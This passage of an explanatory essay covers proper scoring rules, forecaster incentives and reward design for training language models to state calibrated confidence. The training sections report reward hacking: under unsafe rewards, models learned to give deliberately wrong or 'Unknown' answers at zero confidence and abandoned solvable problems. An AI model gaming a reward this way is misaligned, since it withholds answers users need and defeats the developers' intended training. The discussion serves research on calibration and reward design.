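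Since $2p - p^2 = 1 - (1-p)^2$, this score is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. The point matters when the adviser chooses its own answer, because under the Brier penalty alone it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. With the point included, an honest adviser with belief $b$ expects to score $b^2$, so it does better by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

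Other proper rules come from giving some thresholds more weight than others. It helps to count what users lose compared with having a perfect adviser. When the answer is right, each user with a threshold above $p$ wrongly ignores it and loses $1-(2t-1) = 2(1-t)$. When it is wrong, each user with a threshold below $p$ wrongly relies on it and loses $2t$. With a weight of $w(t)$ on threshold $t$, the adviser's penalties are

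$$\text{right: } \int_p^1 2(1-t)\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{wrong: } \int_0^p 2t\,w(t)\,dt.$$

Equal weights, $w(t) = 1$, give the Brier penalties, $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$. If $w(t) = 1/(t(1-t))$, the integrals become $-2\ln p$ and $-2\ln(1-p)$, which are the log score multiplied by $-2$. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at thresholds of 1% and 99%, so the log score mostly reflects users who act on slight risks or act only when nearly certain.

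Under any such weighting, an adviser minimizes its expected penalty by reporting what it believes. If it believes $b$ and reports $p$, the slope of its expected penalty is $2w(p)(p-b)$, so moving the report toward $b$ never raises the expected penalty. The rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. The statistician Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, under mild technical conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of this kind.

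We can check this with the market-stall traders. When their costs are averaged over every price of the cover from 0 to 100, a trader who believes the candid adviser spends 6 a day more than one with perfect foresight. The extra cost is 7 for the cocksure adviser, 7.3 for the timid one and 10.5 for the constant one. Each figure is exactly 50 times that adviser's Brier score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) reports a similar check on the log score with simulated forecasts, in which the weighted costs matched the score to four decimal places.

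### What each rule punishes most

The *spherical score* is another proper rule. An adviser that states confidence $p$ scores $p/\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$ if it is right and $(1-p)/\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$ if it is wrong. The rule weights a threshold of 50% nearly three times as heavily as thresholds near 0 or 1.

The *beta family* lets a developer choose where to put the weight, using $w(t)$ proportional to $t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives the Brier score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use Beta(8,8), which puts most of the weight near 50%, and Beta(2,8), which puts most of it on low probabilities.

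Multiplying a scoring rule by a positive number doesn't change its incentives, so each rule in the table is scaled to give a 50% forecast a penalty of 1. The table shows the penalty for being wrong at higher levels of confidence.

| Rule | Wrong at 60% | Wrong at 90% | Wrong at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Brier | 1.44 | 3.24 | 3.92 |
| Spherical | 1.52 | 3.04 | 3.38 |
| Beta(8,8) | 1.78 | 2.49 | 2.49 |

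The penalties differ little from rule to rule for mistakes made at 60% or 90% confidence, but they diverge at 99%. The log penalty doubles between 90% and 99% and keeps growing, reaching 13.3 at 99.99%, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 4. The Beta(8,8) penalty is almost the same at 90% and 99%, because few of the rule's imaginary users have thresholds between the two.

This can change how the advisers rank. Under the Brier score, the cocksure rain adviser (0.14) beats the timid one (0.146). Under the log score, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, the timid adviser scores 0.47 and the cocksure adviser scores infinity. Even if the cocksure adviser had said 99.9% and 0.1% instead of 100% and 0%, its log penalty would have been 0.97, worse than the constant adviser's 0.61. Both rules rank the candid adviser first.

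The rules also treat overstatement and understatement differently. Consider an adviser that believes 90% and misses by nine points in either direction.

| Rule | Expected loss from saying 99% | Expected loss from saying 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.144 | 0.031 |
| Brier | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| Spherical | 0.0046 | 0.0065 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the rules use different scales. The log score penalises overconfidence almost five times as much as underconfidence. The Brier score penalises them equally, and the spherical score penalises underconfidence slightly more. These figures fit a general result in Machete (2011), *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, that the log score favours errors towards more uncertainty and the spherical score favours errors towards less. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement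 Learning for Confidence Calibration*, design families of proper rewards that can be adjusted to favour either kind of error to a chosen degree. A developer who worries more about vagueness than overconfidence can therefore choose a rule that penalises vagueness more, without giving the adviser an incentive to misreport its confidence.

Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds. Under it, an adviser that gives almost no chance to an event that then happens loses up to 0.8, while a false alarm never loses more than 0.2. That could suit warnings about dangerous drug combinations. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) suggests that weight on low thresholds also helps to punish AI agents that overrate their chance of finishing a task, and uses Beta(2,4) as an example. The integrals support this only when the chance of success is low. An agent that has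 a 10% chance and claims 40% loses, on average, about twice as much from overclaiming under Beta(2,4) as it would with the same total weight spread evenly. An agent that has a 60% chance and claims 90% loses only about a sixth as much. To discourage overclaiming by agents that are already likely to succeed, a developer should put more weight on high thresholds.

### Whose errors count

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, but properness doesn't determine which users' losses should count most. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule over another, and different rules often rank forecasters differently in practice.

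Levinstein proposes weighting each threshold by how likely people are to face a decision there and how much is at stake. For example, a homeowner who thinks the house has a 1% chance of burning down this year will pay far more for insurance than one who thinks the chance is 0.01%. The log score, with its heavy weight near zero, suits that decision fairly well. But it also gives heavy weight to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which affects nobody's insurance. Most thresholds for decisions about picnics and umbrellas are in the middle, so the spherical score may fit those decisions better.

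A forecast's average score can improve while some of its users become worse off. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) found this in thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia. Meteorologists at the country's Bureau of Meteorology edited automatic forecasts by hand, and often held the chance of a storm just below 30% to agree with an earlier outlook. Their edits improved the overall Brier score. For next-day forecasts, they helped users with thresholds between 30% and 53%. But users with thresholds between 22% and 29% would have done better with the unedited forecasts.

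The Bureau's researchers recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, it scores at least as well under every proper rule. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight the rule gives each threshold. In a simulation, the researchers compared a forecaster that halved every probability with one that added random noise. The halving forecaster had the better Brier score, 0.106 against 0.108, but users with thresholds around 20% were better off with the noisy one.

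In medicine, the relative harm of a missed disease and a false alarm may be clearer than how common the disease will be among future patients. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) therefore holds the relative harm of the two errors fixed and averages over how common the disease might be.

### Advisers with other aims

The proofs assume that the adviser cares only about its expected score. An adviser with a stake in the user's decision may have other reasons to be vague. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a prosecutor who knows which 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge who convicts anyone more likely to be guilty than not. If the prosecutor named only the guilty, the judge would convict 30 people. Instead, the prosecutor adds 29 innocent defendants chosen at random and truthfully tells the judge that 30 of these 59 are guilty. As far as the judge knows,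 each has a 51% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 59.

The prosecutor's probabilities, 51% for this group and 0% for everyone else, are perfectly calibrated, but they leave out evidence. The omission would raise the average Brier penalty from 0 to 0.147, which would deter only a prosecutor who valued the score more than the 29 extra convictions.

Letting forecasters choose their questions also distorts their incentives. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) considers platforms that average the Brier score over the questions a person answers. Someone with an average of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because an honest answer would worsen their average in expectation. An AI adviser that can abstain would have the same incentive. Scoring each skipped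 question as if the adviser had stated the base rate would remove that incentive.

Contests cause a different problem because only the top score wins. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report their beliefs, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80% but worsens her expected Brier score.

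Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, modelled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit. He then chose the forecasts that gave him the best chance of finishing in the top five.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaderboards for AI forecasters have the same weakness. If the answers to a set of political questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win, an honest model is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. A model that picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain scores either 0 or 1. Its expected score is twice as bad, but it has a 50% chance of beating every honest model on the leaderboard.

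Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly best in every situation. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores give a higher chance of winning, but Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no significant competition that had adopted a randomised method like this. They propose scoring each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, weighted using the actual outcomes, so that luck matters less. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted later performance better than the usual ones. Their result that honesty is the best strategy covers only an idealised contest that scores forecasts against the true probabilities, which no organiser can observe.

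## Training a model to answer well and state its confidence honestly

Under a proper scoring rule, an adviser whose answer is already fixed scores best on average by stating its true confidence. But a language model in training also chooses the answer, so it can raise its score by picking one whose chance of being right is easy to state. The easiest is an answer that is certain to be wrong, because the model can correctly give it zero confidence.

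Suppose a model is asked a hard trivia question. Its best answer has a 60% chance of being right and its second-best has a 30% chance. It could also give an absurd answer, such as "a teapot". It states its confidence honestly whichever answer it gives.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected Brier penalty | Expected reward if a right answer also earns 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
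| Second-best candidate | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| "A teapot" | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the Brier penalty alone, the teapot gets a perfect score, and even the second-best candidate scores better than the best one. Adding 1 point for a right answer makes the expected reward $p^2$, as shown earlier, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so the model now does best by giving its best candidate. It should still state 60%, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

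The same repair fails for the log score. At 60% confidence, the extra point adds 0.60 on average and the log penalty subtracts 0.67, so the model loses 0.07 on average and would score higher with the teapot. The teapot scores higher whenever the model's best candidate has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but never to zero, because the log penalty for a right answer stated at nearly 0% confidence has no limit.

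### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this problem. A right answer with stated confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$, and a wrong one earns $g(c)$. As $c$ rises, $f(c)$ must rise and $g(c)$ must fall, and the model must get the highest expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. An honest model's expected reward must also rise with its chance of being right, a condition they call "best effort".

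You can test for best effort with a short calculation. An honest model expects $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. If it finds a slightly better answer, this rises at a rate of $f(p) - g(p)$, because small changes in stated confidence make almost no difference near the honest figure. A right answer must therefore earn more than a wrong one at every level of confidence. The gap between the two is smallest near 0%, so a developer only has to check that

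$$f(0) \ge g(0).$$

With 1 point for correctness and the ordinary Brier penalty, a right answer at confidence $c$ earns $f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $g(c) = -c^2$. Both are zero at 0% confidence, so the reward just passes. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, a right answer at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model then earns more on average by writing "a teapot" at 0% confidence whenever its best candidate has less than a 50% chance of being right.

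Tan and colleagues also prove that a reward is safe exactly when you can build it by averaging the points game over users with different confidence thresholds and, optionally, adding a fixed bonus for right answers. The doubled Brier penalty fails because no set of users would produce it.

### Adding a point to the Brier score

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models on this combined reward of 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. They used GRPO and the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasoned about each question, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

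One set of 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers gave the model eight paragraphs per question but often left out one or both of the relevant ones, so it sometimes lacked the evidence to answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
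|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After right-or-wrong training, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, the figures a model gets if it claims 100% confidence in every answer. The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

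Most of the improvement in Brier score came from the model no longer overstating its confidence. The score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.235. The model's ability to tell its better answers from its worse ones therefore accounts for only about 0.025 of the improvement.

In a separate run on mathematics problems, replacing the right-or-wrong reward with the combined one reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and hardly changed accuracy (72.9% to 72.7%). The second model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the model trained with the combined reward, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Starting training with 500 example analyses of uncertainty closed that gap, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

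The reward mattered much more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained on the combined reward raised the error only to 0.09 and made replies less than half as long.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from training with the same reward. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with more than 70% stated confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

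### What happens under an unsafe reward

Damani and colleagues also tried some unsafe rewards and saw no clear sign that models exploited them, but Tan and colleagues did see clear signs of this. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model after training with different rewards. HotpotQA-Modified resembles the questions with missing paragraphs, and DeepMath and BigMath are sets of math problems.

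| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right-or-wrong plus log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Right-or-wrong plus doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
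| Right-or-wrong plus Brier score | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |

Under either score alone, the model learned to give wrong answers to almost every question. Under the doubled Brier penalty, its accuracy more than halved on hard HotpotQA-Modified questions but fell by only about a sixth on easy ones. This roughly matches the calculation, because more of the hard questions fall below the 50% mark. On some questions the model replied "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0.

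Those replies withhold guesses that some users would want, even if a developer might welcome them as honest abstentions. On DeepMath, the model gave up on every problem, including easy ones it would otherwise have solved 53% of the time. On BigMath, the doubled penalty had almost no effect, although the model solved only a third of the hard problems. A developer who tested an unsafe reward on BigMath alone would have missed this failure. Tan and colleagues don't know what makes a model learn the trick.

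Their experiments also suggest a way to keep the log score. They divided the log penalty by about 5.3, which makes the reward safe as long as stated confidence stays above about 0.5%. Accuracy then matched that of right-or-wrong training.

### Rewards that lean towards doubt or certainty

Any strictly proper reward is highest on average when a model's stated confidence exactly matches its chance of being right, but training seldom achieves an exact match. How heavily the reward penalises near misses can therefore affect whether the model ends up overconfident or underconfident. Tan and colleagues tested this with two families of adjustable rewards, each with a setting $k$ that controls how unevenly the reward treats the two kinds of error.

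The *Overconfidence-k* reward weights the imaginary users from the previous section in proportion to $1/(1+kt)$, where $t$ is a user's threshold, so users with low thresholds count most. *Underconfidence-k* is its mirror image, with weights proportional to $1/(1+k(1-t))$. At $k = 4$, the most heavily weighted threshold counts five times as much as the least. If a model has a 50% chance of being right, reporting 30% under Overconfidence-4 lowers its expected reward about 1.4 times as much as reporting 70%. Underconfidence-4 reverses this, penalizing 70% about 1.4 times as much as 30%.

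Training generally biased the models' confidence in the direction their reward favored. Models trained on right-or-wrong rewards were the most overconfident, followed by those trained on Overconfidence-1000, and overconfidence continued to decrease across the rest of the range of rewards. The pattern held across three small models and four sets of questions, with one exception in which the model often failed to follow the required answer format.

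The reward at the underconfident end is $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It meets all the conditions for a safe reward, but accuracy on hard DeepMath problems was 29.2% with it and 41.9% with right-or-wrong training. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 100%, which may have made learning less stable. A safe reward guarantees that the best possible model is accurate and honest, but training may not reach that model.

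### Telling the model a threshold

Wu and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when to abstain. In one, the prompt stated a confidence threshold $t$, chosen at random for each training question. The reward followed the scoring of the points game described earlier, with the penalty for errors set to match the threshold. In theory, a model trained this way should learn to apply whatever threshold the user gives it.

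In practice, the model learned to abstain more often, but its behavior depended little on the threshold. It declined too many questions at a threshold of zero, where it should always guess, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 100%. Wu and colleagues think the constantly changing penalty made the training signal too noisy.

The other method asked the model to state its confidence, and software withheld any answer whose confidence was below the user's threshold. The reward was the average result over users with every threshold, which gives the same combined reward that Damani and colleagues used. This method worked much better. Wu and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems.

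Their main measure, *SNR-Gain*, compares the ratio of right to wrong answers when the model answers everything with the ratio after the software has withheld answers, averaged over all thresholds. The gain is the logarithm of the improvement. If this is the natural logarithm, a gain of 0.806 means that the ratio more than doubled, and 0.207 means that it rose by about a quarter. The last column of the table is accuracy minus the Brier score. This difference is the average result for users with evenly spread thresholds.

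| Model | Accuracy | SNR-Gain | AUROC | Calibration error | Average user's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.084 | 0.715 | 0.632 | −0.31 |
| Trained on right-or-wrong rewards | 36.1% | 0.101 | 0.786 | 0.560 | −0.16 |
| Trained to state its confidence | 38.5% | 0.806 | 0.883 | 0.166 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5, not trained by the researchers | 68.0% | 0.207 | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.47 |

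The small model was better than GPT-5 (a 2025 model) at recognising which of its own answers were wrong. Its calibration error was about the same, but its accuracy was much lower, and the average user would still have done twice as well with GPT-5. These results suggest that training can greatly improve a small model's ability to recognise its own wrong answers, but that this doesn't make up for solving far fewer problems.

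Some of this ability carried over to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. In a version of the model that stated a single confidence per reply, training reduced calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459 and raised AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704. Its calibration error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.451) but clearly worse than that of Grok 4 (0.307), which Wu and colleagues also describe as comparable, and far worse than that of GPT-5 (0.098). The small model had learned to lower its confidence on unfamiliar questions, but not nearly enough. It got only 5.8% of them right, and if it had stated 6% every time, its Brier score would have been 0.055 instead of 0.341.

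The model with the 0.806 gain stated a confidence for each step of its solution, and the software multiplied these to get its confidence in the whole solution. This can hide overconfidence in single steps. If a wrong solution has ten steps at 80% each, the product is 11%, which is reasonably low even though each step's confidence is high. Using the lowest step's confidence instead forces the model to identify the weakest step. That version reached an AUROC of 0.788 on individual steps, against 0.741 for multiplication and 0.617 before training, even though the training data contained only final answers. A user could check the step with the lowest confidence first.

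### Habitual numbers

Language models tend to state the same few high confidence levels whatever the question. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from three small models to many mathematics problems, with ten replies per problem. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the models gave high confidence to wrong answers too.

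Reinforcement learning has trouble breaking this habit because it can reward only what the model tries. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the push towards a confidence value is the probability of stating it multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, so a value the model never states gets no push. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but says 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other. The push towards 30% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model said each number half the time.

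Wang and colleagues saw the effect when they trained Qwen3-8B on the combined reward. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. The model showed a milder form of the constant adviser's fault, mostly shifting between its most common high confidence values to match its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

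Their remedy, *CalibSFT*, gives the model practice with a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. For each question, the researchers collect 50 replies and calculate the share that are right. They set the target confidence for each right reply halfway between that share and 100%, and for each wrong reply halfway between that share and 0%. If 20 of the 50 are right, the targets are 70% for right replies and 20% for wrong ones, which average to the true 40% across all 50. They then train on equal numbers of replies at every target level. The model learns confidence from all the replies but reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't practise making mistakes.

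With this preparation, the combined reward reduced calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Accuracy rose by nearly two percentage points on both. The preparation also improved calibration and AUROC for all four other training methods tested. Used alone, it was less useful, because the model became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones outside mathematics.

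### Confidence before and after reasoning

The *CALIBER* method of Finlay and colleagues trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates what share of its attempts at the question would succeed, and after reasoning, it estimates how likely this particular answer is to be right. A system could use the first estimate to decide whether a question is worth a long attempt that uses a lot of compute, and the second to decide whether to show the answer.

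The researchers had to begin by training the model on the first number alone. All attempts at a question share the same target for that number, so its reward varies little between attempts and the other rewards outweigh it. Without this initial training, the model settled permanently on a handful of values.

On held-out mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.028 after reasoning. The best method with a single confidence figure reached 0.059, and the combined reward alone reached 0.092. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 0.022. A rival method that asked only for confidence before reasoning came close, at 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, so the model had learned to do little more than state its average accuracy.

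To check that matching the targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. On mathematics, the swapped version of the 7-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower calibration error than the original, at 0.024. But on three unfamiliar sets of questions, the original had the lower error for both models, often by a wide margin. For the larger model on trivia questions, the error was 0.111 for the original and 0.256 for the swapped version.

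Reasoning changed the smaller model's confidence only a little on the unfamiliar questions, raising it by an average of 5 percentage points when the model's answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 points when the answer was wrong.

### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration push an overconfident model's confidence in opposite directions. A model's more confident replies tend to be right more often, so training that makes right replies more likely also raises the model's average confidence, which is already too high and which calibration requires lowering.

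The conflict arises during training. It is consistent with the proof that the combined reward favours accurate and honest answers, because the proof describes only the best model that training could reach.

Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the words that state the confidence. For Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched that of right-or-wrong training and was 4.3% higher than with the combined reward.

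Other comparisons give mixed results on how much training for honest confidence lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues found a loss of less than one percentage point. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, which also used Qwen3-8B, the combined reward gave slightly higher accuracy on mathematics (65.3%) than either right-or-wrong training (64.2%) or the split method (64.7%). But Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that it lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and by more than 7 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The effect seems to depend on the model and the details of training, so a developer would have to measure it.

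The split method's reward also has a weakness. Tan and colleagues point out that it uses the absolute distance between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, which is not a proper score. Suppose the target is halfway between the group's success rate and the result of the single attempt, and the model succeeds 70% of the time. The target is then 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. If the model can't tell which attempts are right, absolute distance is smallest on average at 85%, so the model earns the most reward by overstating its confidence. Squared distance would be smallest on average at 70%, the model's actual success rate.

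Lee and Lee's own method has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$, as well as in its answer, $c_a$. It adds a penalty to the combined reward, equal to the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is right and to the square of $c_r$ when the answer is wrong. Compared with the combined reward alone, this reduced calibration error on unfamiliar subjects from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.28 to 0.19 for the Llama model. It also recovered much of the lost accuracy.

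This reward isn't proper either, but it favors understating confidence instead. If both extra penalties have a strength of 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right scores best by stating about 63%. That may do little harm while models remain overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it could make a well-calibrated model vague. In Lee and Lee's tests, almost all the improvement in calibration came from the penalty on wrong answers, which doesn't reward understatement when used alone.

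### Several answers, or a flag in mid-reasoning

A single answer with a single confidence can be a poor fit for questions such as what is causing a patient's fever. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the combined reward to a list of answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is one point for each correct answer on the list, minus the average Brier penalty. If only one answer can be correct, the confidences must total no more than 100%.

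That rule addresses a weakness in single-answer training. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question repeatedly, then added up its confidence in the different answers it gave. The totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but went above it on unfamiliar questions, so the model was overconfident in answers that could not all be right.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three possible diagnoses from a description of a patient. Its lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer. The lists also used little more than a third as much text. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The list is therefore more useful to a doctor deciding which tests to order than to someone who will act on the first suggestion.

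Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and nothing with it. For a model with a probability $p$ of being right, using the marker has the higher expected reward when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p),$$

or whenever $p$ is below about 57%. The reward therefore sets a threshold for hedging, and software can respond to a hedge by looking the fact up before the model finishes its answer. After training, 58.7% of the wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, although part of that rise may have come from completing more replies, since the untrained model had stated a final answer in only 58.9% of them.

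### Rewards for logical coherence

A model's confidence figures can contradict one another even if each looks reasonable. Suppose a model gives 70% to "the bridge opened before 1900" and 50% to "the bridge opened in 1900 or later". Someone who treats these figures as fair prices would pay $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if the first claim is true, and $0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. Exactly one of the claims is true, so they would spend $1.20 and get back $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

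Calibration tests can miss contradictions in a model's confidence because they never compare related questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that models gave lower confidence to a logically easier question 31% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error left these contradictions unchanged.

In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou use Dutch books to train models. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, penalises a model by how much a bettor could win by exploiting its stated probabilities across questions linked by four kinds of logical relation. It made models more coherent than training on the Brier score did, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

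*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that coherence can be checked without knowing the right answers, so developers could apply this kind of training to questions that nobody can grade. But coherence is no substitute for calibration. A model that gives 90% to a false claim and 10% to its negation is coherent about that pair, because the two figures add up to 100%, but it is badly wrong. Checking every combination of claims is also impractical, so *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes checking small groups. It predicts that a model trained this way will stay coherent on new examples of the same patterns but not on more complex patterns.

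### Small models and answer keys

The models trained in these experiments were small. Most had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, the largest had 30 billion, and many came from the Qwen family. GPT-5 and the other leading models used for comparison were only asked for their confidence, so the results don't show how much a leading model would gain from the same training.

Performance on unfamiliar questions remains weak. The models trained by Finlay and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues answered only about one in twenty SimpleQA questions correctly, with calibration errors from 0.30 to 0.46. Because accuracy was so low, nearly all of the calibration error must be overconfidence.

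The training also depended on questions whose answers a program or another model could check, and mistakes in the checking can distort what a model learns. If a model is right 90% of the time but the grader rejects one in ten of its right answers because of their wording, the model will learn to state 81% confidence. Predictions can eventually be checked against events, but much everyday advice is never clearly shown to be right or wrong. These rewards treat every answer as wholly right or wholly wrong, whereas a plan for looking after an elderly parent can be good in some ways and bad in others.

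Even for factual questions, the reward has to specify what a model should do when it lacks information. Tan and colleagues leave open whether it should answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with confidence near 0% and explain what is missing. Either reply can be honest, but the guess also gives the user something to check.

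## Forecasts that stay too close to fifty per cent

Vagueness is easier to detect in forecasting than in most everyday advice, because the outcomes eventually become known. If a forecaster keeps giving 60% to events that happen 85% of the time, the gap will show up in a long enough record. The penalty for this is also easy to calculate. A forecaster who believes the chance is 85% and says so has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1275, and saying 60% instead raises it to 0.19.

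The drop from 85% to 60% is an example from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* argues that language models hedge towards 50% when they predict events. Caution learned in training could cause this, but random variation between answers and averaging forecasts can have the same effect.

### Learned caution

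Alur and colleagues call preference training the likely cause, but they did not test this. Their evidence is two forecasts by OpenAI's o3 model, both for the month to 20 August 2024.

One question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise. The model found that the index had risen in about 61% of past months, started at 62%, listed some risks and lowered its estimate to 60%. The index rose, but one outcome can't show that 60% was too low.

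The other question was whether César Cielo would keep his world record for the 50-metre freestyle. The model calculated a better than 99% chance that the record would last through any given week. It then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". This looks more like a habit of caution, though some allowance made sense because the month included the Paris Olympics. If 98% was right, the last cut added only 0.0001 to the expected Brier penalty. Hedging does far more damage in the middle of the scale, where a forecast can fall 25 points short of the right probability.

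### Why averages are too timid

A language model can give quite different forecasts when asked the same question twice. The AIA system therefore has ten agents search the news and forecast independently. On questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, the average of the ten had a Brier score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

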